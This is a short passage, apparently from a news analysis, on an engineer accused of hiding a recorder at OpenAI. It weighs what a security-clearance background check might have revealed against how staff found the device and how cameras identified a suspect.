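Questions about his current life would have been more likely to reveal a problem. A clearance applicant has to list close foreign contacts and foreign bank accounts, and prosecutors say he had at least two accounts in Saudi Arabia. An investigator could have asked what the royal wanted from him if he had described the job offers honestly, and a colleague might have known about them even if he had hidden them. None of this would have shown that he planned to record anyone, and plenty of innocent engineers get job offers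 from abroad.

OpenAI's staff found the recorder after noticing something behind a television, and investigators then used the company's cameras to identify a suspect. Measures like these work the same way whether an employee grew up in Riyadh or Ohio, and they can catch someone whose intentions changed long after a background check.
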